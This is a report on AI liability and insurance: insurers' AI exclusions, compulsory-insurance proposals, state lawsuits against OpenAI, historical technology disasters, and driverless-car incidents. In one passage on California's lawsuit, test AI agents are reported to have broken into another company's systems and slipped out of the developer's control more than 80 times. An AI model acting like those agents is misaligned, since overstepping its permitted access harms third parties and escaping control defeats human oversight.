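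Scanner manufacturers could fix the problem and charge hospitals for it, whereas DuPont couldn't redesign another company's jaw implant, and a safer one would have earned it only a few cents more. Companies that build AI models are more like the scanner manufacturers, since AI is their main business and they can change their models. A company that has added a chatbot to its payroll software as a free extra is more like DuPont. If the chatbot brought even a modest risk of ruinous lawsuits, the easiest response would be to remove it.

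### When the state takes the largest losses

Some risks are hard to insure even when everyone agrees on the odds. Suppose an insurer has 10,000 customers, each with a 1 percent chance a year of losing $1 million. If the losses are independent, the insurer pays about $100 million a year and almost never more than $140 million. If all the customers depend on the same thing and have their losses in the same year, it pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other. The average cost is the same, but one bad year would bankrupt most insurers.

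Nuclear power was hard to insure from the start, because one accident could injure people and contaminate property across a region. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 allowed American companies to build reactors by limiting what they could owe after an accident. At first, private insurers covered $60 million and the government promised another $500 million. Today the owner's insurance covers the first $500 million. If damages exceed that, the owners of all the country's large reactors pay up to roughly $160 million per reactor, in yearly instalments, which brings the total to about $16 billion. Each owner therefore has a financial reason to care how safely the others run their plants.

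Above $16 billion, the nuclear industry owes nothing more, and Congress would have to decide whether to compensate the remaining victims. The limit could matter, since compensation after Fukushima has cost several times that much. Critics call the limit a subsidy because reactor owners don't pay for insurance against the worst accidents.

Before September 2001, terrorism insurance was profitable, though insurers had hardly thought to charge for it. The attacks cost them more than $30 billion. The companies that insure insurers stopped covering terrorism, and within six months 45 states had allowed insurers to exclude it from commercial policies. Lenders often require insurance on a building, so new projects became harder to finance. The Real Estate Roundtable, a lobby group that wanted federal help, counted $15.5 billion of property deals that had stalled or collapsed. Owners of existing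 office towers mostly kept them open.

Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act in November 2002, 14 months after the September 11 attacks. It requires insurers to offer terrorism cover, and the government shares the losses if the Treasury certifies an attack and insured losses exceed $200 million. Under the 2019 renewal, an insurer first pays a deductible equal to 20 percent of its premiums from the previous year, and the government pays 80 percent of the rest. An insurer with $1 billion in premiums and $700 million in claims would pay the $200 million deductible plus 20 percent of the remaining $500 million, for a total of $300 million. The Treasury can recover some of its share later through a charge on policyholders. Neither insurers nor the government pays for losses above $100 billion in a year.

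### The AI exclusions of 2025 and 2026

Insurers have begun to exclude AI before it has caused any loss of this kind. Most business policies used not to mention AI, and insurers paid for AI-related losses because nothing excluded them. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, says lawyers call this "silent AI" and gives the example of a faulty AI vision system that passes a whole production run of defective goods, so that one error leads to thousands of identical claims.

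The Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk, writes the standard forms that most American general liability policies are based on. Three optional exclusions for generative AI became available in January 2026. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) includes Verisk's descriptions of them.

| ISO form | Losses it excludes if they arise from generative AI |
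|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, which includes defamation |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage under policies for products and completed work |

Verisk's exclusions define generative AI broadly, as any machine-based system trained on data that can create "content or responses", according to *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, from Big "I", a trade association of insurance agents. A builder who used AI for one cost estimate might lose cover for a later claim about that job, Rosanes (2026) writes in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*. The insurer W.R. Berkley wrote an even broader exclusion for "any actual or alleged use" of AI, which a plaintiff's lawyer could trigger just by mentioning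 AI in a complaint.

AIG, Great American and Berkley are among the insurers that asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI from their coverage, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*. A study by the Washington think tank CSIS, *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), counts more than 60 such insurers, including Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway, Tokio Marine and Fairfax. State regulators approved more than 80 percent of the requests. Florida, Connecticut and Maryland approved the most, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*.

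These approvals don't show how many customers have lost cover. Trades Coverage, an insurance seller, found 4,078 state filing records for AI exclusions by the end of July, 2,369 of them in force. Each record only allows an insurer to use the wording, although the headline of Rosanes (2026), *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*, describes the records as policies. AIG, for example, has said it has no current plans to use its exclusion. In September, *Most carriers are silent on AI* (Rosanes, 2026) reported that most insurers still hadn't addressed AI in their policies. Jergler quotes a lawyer who expects the extent of the lost cover to become clear only as customers renew.

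The law firm Fenwick warns that insurers are also narrowing AI cover in policies for cyberattacks, technology errors, company directors and employment disputes, sometimes through a revised definition that a customer could easily miss. Verisk confirmed in July that it was drafting further exclusions for AI agents. Some people in the insurance business think this is going too far. *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) quotes the head of Marsh, a large insurance broker, who warned of "real confusion and uncertainty".

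Insurers have reasons to be wary of AI. Lawsuits over generative AI in the United States more than doubled between 2024 and 2025, according to figures cited by CSIS. Losses from false or faked AI output have ranged from 812 Canadian dollars, for an Air Canada chatbot's mistake, to $25 million, which the engineering firm Arup lost to criminals who used AI to imitate its executives. Insurers also can't see how their customers use AI, and a fault in one popular model could affect thousands of customers at once.

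But insurers haven't yet paid much for harm caused by ordinary businesses that use AI. *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* (Sellers, 2026) describes a study of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits in which such businesses barely appear. The exclusions are therefore mostly a precaution against future claims.

### What cover is still on sale

Businesses can buy insurance specifically for AI, but not much of it. Armilla, which sells policies backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, covers mistakes and poor performance by AI systems up to $25 million per customer. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) offers up to $50 million of cover for AI agents that pass its safety certification. Munich Re, a German company, pays when a customer's AI performs below an agreed level of accuracy. CFC, a British insurer, added explicit AI cover to seven of its product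 lines in June 2026.

These products can leave customers with gaps in coverage. AXA XL's addition to its cyber policy covers companies that develop or run their own generative models but not those that use a service such as ChatGPT. Testudo, a start-up, insures businesses that use other companies' AI but, according to Big "I", won't yet insure the developers.

AI developers have far less insurance than they might need. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million of cover for AI risks, while it faces claims in the billions. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion of its own money to settle a copyright case. Both companies have considered setting up insurance subsidiaries, but these mostly set aside the parent's own money.

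AI developers also pass much of the risk to customers. OpenAI's standard business contract caps its liability to a customer at the amount the customer paid in the previous 12 months. A firm that spends $50,000 a year on a chatbot and then loses a $5 million lawsuit over its advice could recover at most 1 percent of the loss from OpenAI. The main exception is intellectual property claims, against which the large developers agree to defend their customers. A business whose own insurance policy excludes AI may therefore have to pay for an injury itself.

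### The states' lawsuits against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026, after AI agents the company was testing broke into another firm's systems in July. The California Attorney General argues in the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI removed safeguards from models it knew to be dangerous and failed to watch them properly. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint also alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times, but publicly disclosed only 27 of those incidents. As of early December, no ruling had been reported.

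The state wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices, return improperly obtained money and give up any profits from them. It is also asking for penalties of $2,500 from each of the two defendants for every violation. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the total would be $400,000. But California courts have sometimes counted each person a company misled as a separate violation, and a million misled customers would bring the total to $5 billion. None of the main demands would take ChatGPT off the market, but an order restricting how OpenAI tests its models could matter more than the penalties because it could delay new products.

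Florida's suit, filed on 1 June, is more directly about the product. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that the state claims damages for negligence and under strict liability, which makes a seller pay for harm from a defective product even if the seller was careful. The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* accuses the company of marketing ChatGPT to children while concealing its risks. A Florida victory on strict liability would encourage private claims from injured users in other states. OpenAI's potential liability could then grow with every additional customer, as the vaccine manufacturers' did.

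### Trout's proposal for compulsory insurance

Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposes modeling AI liability on the system used for nuclear power. The rules would apply to "Critical AI Occurrences", events in which a frontier model causes a catastrophic loss or easily could have. The developer would be liable even if it had been careful, and no one else in the supply chain would be liable. The developer's liability would be capped, and it would have to carry insurance.

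Trout's main reason for making insurance compulsory is that a developer can't pay more than it owns. A company worth $10 billion that might cause $200 billion of damage has little financial reason to worry about the last $190 billion. Trout also expects competition to favour whichever developer most underestimates the danger, since that company will go ahead when others hesitate. An insurer with its own money at stake could correct this optimism by studying the risks, monitoring the developer and demanding precautions. Trout expects insurers to lobby for stricter regulation as well, and sees compulsory insurance as a supplement to regulation.

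The plan would give victims a clear party to sue, and they wouldn't have to prove what went wrong inside a model. It would also protect suppliers in DuPont's position. But making the developer solely liable could give its customers less reason to be careful, the reverse of what Helland and Tabarrok found among pilots. A hospital that connects an unsuitable model to its drug pumps deserves some of the blame. Victims or taxpayers would also bear any loss above the limit on liability.

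Insurers also probably would not supervise AI developers well. CSIS describes research by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who found that cyber insurers competed on price, asked shallow questions about security and often reimbursed ransoms, which may have encouraged more attacks. Nuclear insurers had an easier job, with about a hundred American reactors to inspect, all in known places and under one regulator, whereas businesses have built the leading AI models into millions of processes. Trout's proposal partly avoids this difficulty by insuring a few developers instead of all their customers, but an insurer would still need to judge how those customers might use a model.

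*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) raises two further problems. AI can do harm in countries whose courts have no power over its developer. And governments support vaccine and nuclear compensation partly because the public benefits from immunity and electricity, but it's less clear that taxpayers should take on risks for private AI companies. This second objection applies less to compulsory insurance itself than to the public backstop it might need.

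The most immediate obstacle is that the insurance barely exists. If the law required a developer to carry $10 billion of cover and insurers would sell only $300 million, the developer would have to stop. Insurers would then have decided whether the public could have the technology, though some people who fear AI would welcome the halt. A workable requirement would probably start low or add a shared fund like the one for nuclear reactors. CSIS cites a proposal by AIUC and others for about $500 million of private cover per developer, with an industry fund in the low tens of billions of dollars above it.

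### When a gap in insurance would stop AI sales

CSIS argues that for many businesses, perhaps most, an activity they can't insure is effectively prohibited. It has an interest in the subject, since Fathom, a non-profit that promotes one of the study's proposed remedies, sponsored the study. The claim is true in some trades. In 2012 the United States and Europe blocked insurance for tankers carrying Iranian oil, and exports fell sharply. Nearly all major oil ports require tankers to be insured, so an uninsured ship couldn't unload there.

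Few customers ask for a similar certificate before they let a supplier use AI, and many businesses may not know that their policy excludes AI. An insurance gap would therefore stop a business from using AI only if the business knew about the gap, couldn't afford replacement cover, and had a client, lender or licensing body that insisted on cover. A firm that doesn't have to insure could still choose to take the risk, as the AI developers already do.

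Developers would stop selling only if courts awarded damages larger than their AI business could earn, or if lenders refused them money because of such awards. Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, two American scholars of insurance law, think fears about insuring AI will prove exaggerated. They point out that existing policies already pay some claims, and they expect a specialist market to grow as it did for cyberattacks, though that market took about 20 years to develop. So far they have had no reason to change their minds.

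A catastrophe could quickly create these conditions. Insurers might refuse claims from thousands of businesses in the same month, which would alert everyone else to the exclusions. After September 2001, insurers needed months to get permission to exclude terrorism, but many already have permission to exclude AI. Since most business policies last a year, insurers could remove AI cover from much of the American market within twelve months. Builders, clinics and other firms that must show proof of insurance would then have to find special cover or stop using AI for the excluded work.

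A government rescue might take some time. Congress took about two years to pass a law after DTP manufacturers withdrew, about six after implant suppliers withdrew, and eight after Cessna stopped production. In each case, lawmakers were helping an industry whose products they wanted to keep.

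## How often does a disaster end a technology, and does the end last?

People who wonder whether a disaster could end the use of AI often bring up the *Hindenburg*. Steamboats kept running after the boilers of the *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati in April 1838 and killed more than a hundred people, so hardly anyone mentions that disaster. People remember the disasters that ended something, which means the famous cases suffer from selection bias.

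The distortion can be large. Suppose disasters strike 100 technologies and five of them disappear. If people remember all five but only 10 of the 95 that survived, they will think a disaster ends a technology one time in three, when the true rate is one in 20.

A fairer test would choose the disasters before looking at what followed. Carpentier and Suret (2015), in *Stock market and deterrence effect*, did something like this for companies, following share prices for up to a year after 161 major accidents reported on the front page of the New York Times over half a century. The average loss lasted, mainly because of airlines and cases in which a government intervened. After environmental accidents, the average loss disappeared within a year, although some large firms lost huge sums. *How Does the Stock Market Respond to Chemical Disasters?* examined explosions at chemical plants and refineries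 between 1990 and 2005 and found that share prices fell by an average of 1.3 percent over two days, and by more when people were hurt or toxic chemicals escaped.

These studies don't show how often disasters end technologies, because a company's shares can recover while one of its technologies disappears. But they suggest that even the firm responsible usually survives a front-page accident.

### Three industries that carried on

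Just after midnight on 3 December 1984, more than 40 tons of methyl isocyanate, a poisonous chemical used to make pesticides, escaped from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India. Water had entered a storage tank and started a reaction. Refrigeration would have slowed the reaction, but staff had moved the equipment to another part of the plant. Neither the scrubber for neutralising the gas nor the tower for burning it was working. The National Research Council's *The Use and Storage of Methyl Isocyanate (MIC) at Bayer CropScience* (2012) puts the immediate deaths at close to 3,800. Many thousands more people died later or never regained their health.

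Kalra, Henderson and Raines (1995), in *Contagion Effects in the Chemical Industry Following the Bhopal Disaster*, found that Union Carbide's shares fell by about a third relative to the market and were still down 26 percent after 20 trading days. Other American chemical companies lost less than 3 percent at worst. Within those 20 days they had recovered the whole loss, including those that worked with similar chemicals.

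Union Carbide also made methyl isocyanate at a plant in Institute, West Virginia. The plant closed for several months, installed $5 million of safety equipment and restarted. In August 1985 a leak of other chemicals there sent 136 people to hospital, but the plant stayed in business. DuPont, which had been a customer, developed a way to make methyl isocyanate and use it up almost instantly, so it no longer needed to store any.

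The Institute plant's last owner, Bayer, did not stop making the chemical until March 2011. By then, according to the National Research Council, American regulators had banned one of the pesticides made with it, Bayer had agreed to drop another, and residents had won a court order delaying a restart. Down To Earth's *Unchecked* reported that manufacturers in India were still using the chemical in the early 2000s to make the same pesticide the Bhopal plant had made.

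The wider chemical industry grew from $171 billion worldwide in 1970 to $4.12 trillion in 2010, according to Chemistry World's *The global cost of poor chemical management is high*. That is about a 24-fold increase, or roughly fourfold after adjusting for American inflation. Bhopal's main legacy was regulation. In the United States, a 1986 law required companies to tell neighbouring communities about dangerous chemicals, and rules on managing plant safety followed in 1992.

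On 20 April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 workers, and oil poured from BP's well for 87 days. *Moratorium, Jobs, and Oil Revenue*, from the national commission on the spill, describes the six-month moratorium that followed on drilling in water deeper than 500 feet, which halted work on 33 rigs in the Gulf from 30 May. A federal court threw out the ban, but the government reissued it in July, then lifted it early in October. Companies went on pumping oil from existing wells almost as before, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. lifts moratorium on deep-water drilling in Gulf of Mexico* (2010).

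Rig owners expected the ban to end. CNNMoney (2010) reported that they kept skilled workers on the payroll so that they could restart quickly. The government's main new condition addressed BP's months-long failure to stop the flow of oil in the Gulf. Each operator now had to show that it could promptly get equipment to contain a blowout, according to the Department of the Interior's announcement *Salazar*.

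The pause reduced output later, when companies hadn't drilled enough new wells to replace the ones running down. Partly for this reason, Gulf production fell from about 1.55 million barrels a day in 2010 to about 1.25 million in 2013. Production passed its earlier peak in 2016. The offshore safety regulator, BSEE (2026), announced that American offshore production had reached a record 714 million barrels in 2025. *Contrary to a BOEM press release, 2025 was not a record year* (Bud's Offshore Energy, 2026) disputes this, citing Energy Information Administration figures of 697 million barrels, level with 2019. But it agrees that the Gulf had its best month ever in January 2026, at 2.06 million barrels a day.

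Political interest faded before the oil industry recovered. The government split the old regulator into three bodies, but the Congressional Research Service's *Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill* (2014) found that, apart from one law, the laws Congress passed after the spill mostly dealt with short-term matters.

Steam boilers stayed in wide use through a century of deadly explosions. A federal report in 1848 recorded 233 explosions on American steamboats since 1816, with more than 2,500 deaths. In 1852 Congress required pressure tests and licensed engineers on passenger steamboats, but in 1865 the *Sultana* blew up on the Mississippi, killing more than 1,100 people. Steam power in American factories grew roughly sevenfold between 1870 and 1900.

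The water wheel was a poor substitute for the steam engine because it needed a river. Factory owners could also buy safer boilers. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866, sent inspectors to the boilers it insured, and engineers published a common American design code in 1915. Electric motors, turbines and diesel engines eventually replaced most steam engines because they were cheaper and more convenient.

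### Withdrawals that ended

Polio vaccination survived a disaster at its beginning. The US government licensed Jonas Salk's vaccine on 12 April 1955. Within two weeks children were falling ill, because some of the vaccine from one manufacturer, Cutter Laboratories, contained live virus. Paul Offit's history *The Cutter Incident* (2005) estimates that the contaminated vaccine caused 40,000 mostly mild cases of polio, left 200 people with some degree of paralysis and killed 10. The government suspended the whole programme on 7 May, but within weeks it was clearing other manufacturers' vaccine for use.

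American polio cases fell from about 29,000 in 1955 to about 5,500 in 1957, which could not have happened if most parents had refused the vaccine. Investigators had traced the illness to particular batches, and the government now required better filtering and more sensitive tests for live virus. Parents also had nothing else that protected children nearly as well. Cutter never made polio vaccine again, and the lawsuits against it helped create the kind of liability that later drove other vaccine makers out of the market.

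Thalidomide was off the market for much longer. The West German company Grünenthal sold it as a sedative from 1957, and pregnant women took it for morning sickness. By the usual estimate, it caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 babies before the company withdrew it in November 1961. Three years later, Jacob Sheskin, a doctor in Jerusalem, gave it to a leprosy patient who couldn't sleep, and the patient's painful skin sores cleared up within days. American regulators, who had never approved the drug as a sedative, approved it for this complication of leprosy in 1998 and for a bone-marrow cancer in 2006.

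The American controls targeted the cause of the harm, which was use during pregnancy. Doctors, pharmacies and patients had to register, women who could become pregnant had to take regular pregnancy tests and use two forms of contraception, and no one could get more than 28 days' supply at a time. In Brazil, where leprosy was more common and controls were weaker, thalidomide went on causing birth defects. A close chemical relative, Revlimid, earned its manufacturer $12.8 billion in 2021. Thalidomide had lost its original market, where patients could take other sedatives, and returned for patients who had few alternatives.

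Gene therapy shows how long a young technology can take to recover when its benefits are still unproven. In September 1999 Jesse Gelsinger, who was 18 and had a mild form of a rare liver disorder, died four days after researchers at the University of Pennsylvania injected him with a virus carrying a corrective gene. Regulators found that the team had not properly reported earlier side effects and had treated Gelsinger although his liver was working too poorly for him to qualify. The university and the lead researcher held shares in a company that stood to profit.

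The number of new gene therapy trials worldwide fell by about a fifth in 2000, from nearly 120 in 1999, and stayed near or below the 1999 level for most of the next decade. A second setback came in 2002, when children in a French trial began to develop leukaemia because the virus used to deliver the new gene had inserted it beside one that promotes cancer. American regulators halted 27 similar trials in January 2003. China, however, approved a gene therapy for cancer that October.

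Researchers regained confidence by changing the viruses and showing that the treatments worked. In small trials in 2008, gene therapy improved the sight of people with an inherited form of blindness. Europe approved its first gene therapy in 2012, 13 years after Gelsinger's death, and the United States approved its first in 2017. The next year Novartis paid $8.7 billion for a gene-therapy company. Some of the delay would have happened anyway, since a review for the US National Institutes of Health had concluded in 1995 that no gene therapy trial had yet clearly helped patients.

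### Harm that built up slowly

The most complete withdrawals followed years of research into gradual harm, not a single accident. Asbestos, leaded petrol and the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) that damage the ozone layer all lost their main markets this way.

| Product | Evidence of harm | Main substitutes | Law | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestos | Lung damage from 1898, cancer from the 1930s | Glass fibre, cellulose, plastics | European Union ban complete in 2005 | Over a million tonnes mined a year |
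| Leaded petrol | Poisoned workers in 1924, harm to children from the 1970s | Unleaded petrol | US ban for road vehicles in 1996 | Fuel for small piston aircraft |
| CFCs | A chemical theory in 1974, the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985 | Less harmful refrigerants and propellants | Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Old equipment and a few exempt uses |

Leaded petrol is the best test of whether the accident mattered, because it had a fatal one early on. In October 1924, five workers died after exposure to the lead additive at a Standard Oil refinery in New Jersey, and dozens were hospitalised, some of them hallucinating. Several cities and states banned the fuel, and the manufacturer stopped selling it in May 1925. A committee appointed by the US Surgeon General then found no good reason to prohibit it. Sales resumed in 1926, and most drivers used leaded petrol for the next half-century.

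Leaded petrol began to decline in the 1970s, partly because American clean-air rules led carmakers to fit catalytic converters. Lead ruins these converters, so new cars from 1975 needed unleaded fuel. Studies of children's blood then strengthened the case for removing lead from the remaining petrol. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021. Although lead's harm is very well documented, many small aircraft still burn leaded fuel because their engines have been hard to run safely on anything else.

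American companies had largely stopped using asbestos before the law required them to. The United States used about 800,000 tonnes in 1973 and only about 40,000 in 1990. By then, lawsuits from sick workers had pushed Johns-Manville, the largest manufacturer, into bankruptcy. A court overturned most of a federal ban in 1991, but use kept falling. In 2024 the government banned the last type still in use. But Russia, Kazakhstan and China still mine asbestos, and India imports large amounts for cheap roofing.

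CFCs were abandoned faster, partly because only a few companies made them. The discovery of the ozone hole in 1985 also had an effect somewhat like an accident's, since it was sudden and alarming and came just before governments negotiated limits. DuPont, the largest producer, announced in March 1988 that it would stop making CFCs. It had put little effort into substitutes in the early 1980s, when it saw no market for them, but resumed work once regulation looked likely. So a substitute doesn't have to be ready in advance if the law gives companies a reason to develop one.

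AI companies might lose more customers to gradual evidence of harm, such as studies of chatbots that feed delusions, than to a single disaster. But such evidence can take a long time to have its full effect. Governments took decades to deal with asbestos and leaded petrol. They acted sooner on CFCs. The United States banned them from most aerosol sprays in 1978, four years after the first warning, but developed countries didn't finish phasing them out until 1996. In all three cases researchers had to measure the same harm repeatedly. They could do so because the substances didn't change, whereas an AI company may replace the model under study before the results come out.

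### A refusal without a disaster

Europe turned away from genetically modified crops although nobody had shown that eating them made anyone ill. Starting in 1996, two British supermarket chains sold clearly labelled purée made from modified tomatoes, and customers bought about 1.8 million cans. In August 1998 the scientist Arpad Pusztai said on television that modified potatoes had harmed rats. Other scientists strongly criticised the experiment, but within a year the main British supermarkets were removing modified ingredients from their own-brand products.

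Shoppers had a recent reason to distrust official reassurance. In March 1996 the British government had admitted that BSE, a fatal cattle disease, had probably spread to people who ate beef, after years of saying that beef was safe. The new crops also offered shoppers very little, since farmers and seed companies got most of the benefit and the new maize tasted the same as ordinary maize.

The European Union approved no new genetically modified crops between October 1998 and May 2004. Since 2015 its members have been able to ban growing them without proving that they are dangerous, and more than half have done so. About 200 million hectares of modified crops are grown worldwide, but within the EU only Spain and Portugal grow a significant amount. Yet European farmers feed their animals millions of tonnes of imported modified soya every year, and meat from those animals needs no special label.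 Europe withdrew from the uses that shoppers could see but kept importing the feed, which was expensive to replace. Its resistance to the visible uses may also be weakening, since European negotiators provisionally agreed in December 2025 to relax the rules for many gene-edited plants.

### Collections of abandoned technologies

Two research projects have looked for such cases more systematically. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which people could expect to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harm to others. Its researchers have studied three in detail: geoengineering to cool the planet, nuclear power in some countries, and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers. *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists candidates that AI Impacts has not investigated, including CFCs, airships and genetically modified crops.

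One reason withdrawals last, according to AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, is that a technology usually gets cheaper as people make more of it, so stopping its use also stops its improvement. If the cost falls by 20 percent each time total production doubles, a technology whose production stops at 100 units will end up costing almost twice as much as a rival that starts at the same cost and reaches 800. By the time public fear has faded, the abandoned technology may no longer be worth buying.

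AI Impacts is less certain about disasters. Opponents of nuclear power often mention Fukushima, but it is unclear whether the accident caused their opposition or only gave them a memorable example. The project's biggest doubt is about how strongly developers were tempted in the first place. Getting vaccines a month earlier would have been worth billions to the public, but a drug company might have earned little extra from it. AI developers expect to keep much more of their products' value, so they have a stronger reason to continue.

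Maas, a legal scholar who studies AI governance, has compiled a longer list of about 160 candidate cases of delay, restraint or abandonment. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), Maas argues that people underestimate how often societies give up technologies. The weapons that states built are well known, but a cancelled project leaves little trace, and people who do hear of it may assume it would never have worked. The *Hindenburg* creates the opposite bias. One of the essay's best examples is that states abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they had started or considered.

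Few of Maas's examples followed a disaster. Governments cancelled projects because of cost, treaties or quarrels between departments. Some of the causes he gives are open to dispute. The essay attributes the decline of early electric cars to buyers who found petrol cars more masculine, but weak batteries are at least as good an explanation. The version posted for other researchers, *The History, Epistemology and Strategy of Technological Restraint*, says that many of the cases need further analysis. It adds that several features that made restraint easier in the past, such as a long wait before any profitable use, are weaker or missing in AI.

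Both collections began with a search for technologies that people had resisted. They can help explain how resistance works, but they can't be used to calculate a rate because they leave out comparable cases in which people went ahead. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* used a better method for a different question. It searched two existing datasets, with 135 and 21 entries, for technologies whose progress had paused for outside reasons. A similar search that started from a complete list of disasters would be worth doing.

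### What base rate can be defended

Without such a list, the cases described so far give a rough count. Nine technologies suffered a sudden major disaster: passenger airships, jet airliners, supersonic airliners, nuclear power, chemical manufacturing, deepwater drilling, steam boilers, polio vaccination and gene therapy. Two, airships and supersonic airliners, then disappeared from regular passenger service worldwide. Both had weak finances and a cheaper or faster rival.

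Two in nine is 22 percent, but that is a poor estimate of the true rate. Even if the nine were a random sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 3 and 60 percent. They are not random, since people who warn about AI made airships an obvious choice. Adding railways, passenger ships, dams and coal mines, which have all continued after single accidents that killed hundreds of people, would lower the figure to 15 percent. A longer list of familiar industries would lower it further.

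The evidence supports a looser claim, that a single disaster leads to worldwide abandonment in fewer than one case in five, and probably far fewer. Temporary halts are much more common. In all nine cases except steam boilers, a government or the operators stopped at least part of the activity for a while. Where the activity resumed, the halt had lasted from weeks for polio vaccine to years for many of Japan's reactors.

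How far this applies to AI depends partly on what counts as one technology. The first Comet model never carried passengers again after 1954, but jet travel flourished, and other sedatives stayed on sale after thalidomide failed. AI is closer in breadth to the chemical industry than to any one aircraft or drug, so a disaster is less likely to end AI completely but quite likely to end particular products.

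AI may also be more valuable than any technology in the sample. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) observes that there are few historical examples of governments regulating a technology that could raise output tenfold, because few if any such technologies have existed. Users should be slower to abandon a more valuable technology, but AI's greater power could also make the disaster worse than any these industries have survived. Past rates can't show which effect would be stronger.

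## What has happened to AI markets after incidents so far?

AI's accident record is short, and its best-known accidents involve driverless cars. Since 2018, three leading American developers have had to take cars off the road after an incident. Uber and Cruise have since left the business, while Waymo has grown many times over.

### Uber, Cruise and Waymo

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road. Federal investigators found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. But the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and each time it restarted its prediction of her path. Uber had switched off the Volvo's built-in emergency braking while the software was driving, and the employee who was supposed to take over in an emergency was looking at a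 phone.

Uber stopped its road tests, and Arizona's governor suspended its permission to resume them. Toyota and Nvidia briefly paused their own tests. In surveys by the motoring organisation AAA, the share of American drivers who said they would be afraid to ride in a driverless car rose from 63 percent in late 2017 to 73 percent in spring 2018. But Arizona let Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, keep driving, and Waymo opened a paid service near Phoenix in December 2018.

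Uber restarted its tests in Pittsburgh the same month, and in April 2019 investors including Toyota put $1 billion into the unit at a valuation of $7.25 billion. By December 2020 the pandemic had sharply reduced demand for Uber's ordinary rides, and the unit was still losing large sums. Uber transferred it to the start-up Aurora in a deal that valued the unit at about $4 billion and included a $400 million investment by Uber in Aurora. The crash had delayed the programme by most of a year and badly damaged its reputation, but investors had backed it afterwards, so the crash alone doesn't explain the sale. Uber now sells rides in Waymo's cars in some cities.

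Cruise, owned by General Motors, lost its business much faster after a less deadly accident. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of an empty Cruise car. The car braked but ran over her. Its software then misclassified the accident as a side collision, so the car pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

Three weeks later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits. Its main reasons were that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information. According to the DMV, Cruise had shown officials footage of the collision but not of the dragging. Cruise denied hiding anything. A law firm it hired found that employees had tried to play the full video in meetings with regulators, sometimes over a poor internet connection, but hadn't mentioned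 the dragging. The law firm blamed bad leadership and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators.

Cruise took its driverless cars off the road nationwide, recalled 950 of them, lost its chief executive and cut about a quarter of its staff. It later admitted giving federal investigators a false report. In December 2024 General Motors (GM), which had put more than $10 billion into Cruise, stopped funding the taxi service. GM cited growing competition and the time and money the service still needed. It expected to save more than $1 billion a year.

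Uber was testing again within nine months of its car killing someone, but Cruise never again carried paying passengers without a driver. Cruise's lack of candour probably explains some of the difference, because regulators who can't trust a company's reports have to assume that its other accidents may be worse than they look. But Cruise's service was also expensive to run, and its owner had good financial reasons to close it. Argo AI, a developer backed by Ford and Volkswagen, had no notorious accident but closed in October 2022 because its owners no longer expected a profit soon.

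Almost all the commercial harm from Cruise's accident fell on Cruise. After Cruise's suspension, California regulators delayed Waymo's planned expansion for further review, then approved it in March 2024. Investors put $5.6 billion into Waymo in October 2024 and another $16 billion in February 2026. Waymo's ridership grew from about 10,000 rides a week in mid-2023 to 100,000 in August 2024 and 250,000 in April 2025. Some of Cruise's passengers must have switched to Waymo, but Waymo was adding cars and cities anyway, so nobody can say how much of its growth came from them.

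On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into a construction closure on Highway 101 south of San Francisco, according to *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026). Another was filmed trying to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic. California's DMV banned Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that cars had kept entering construction zones despite earlier corrective measures. Waymo replied that nobody was hurt and no car hit anything at the Highway 101 site.

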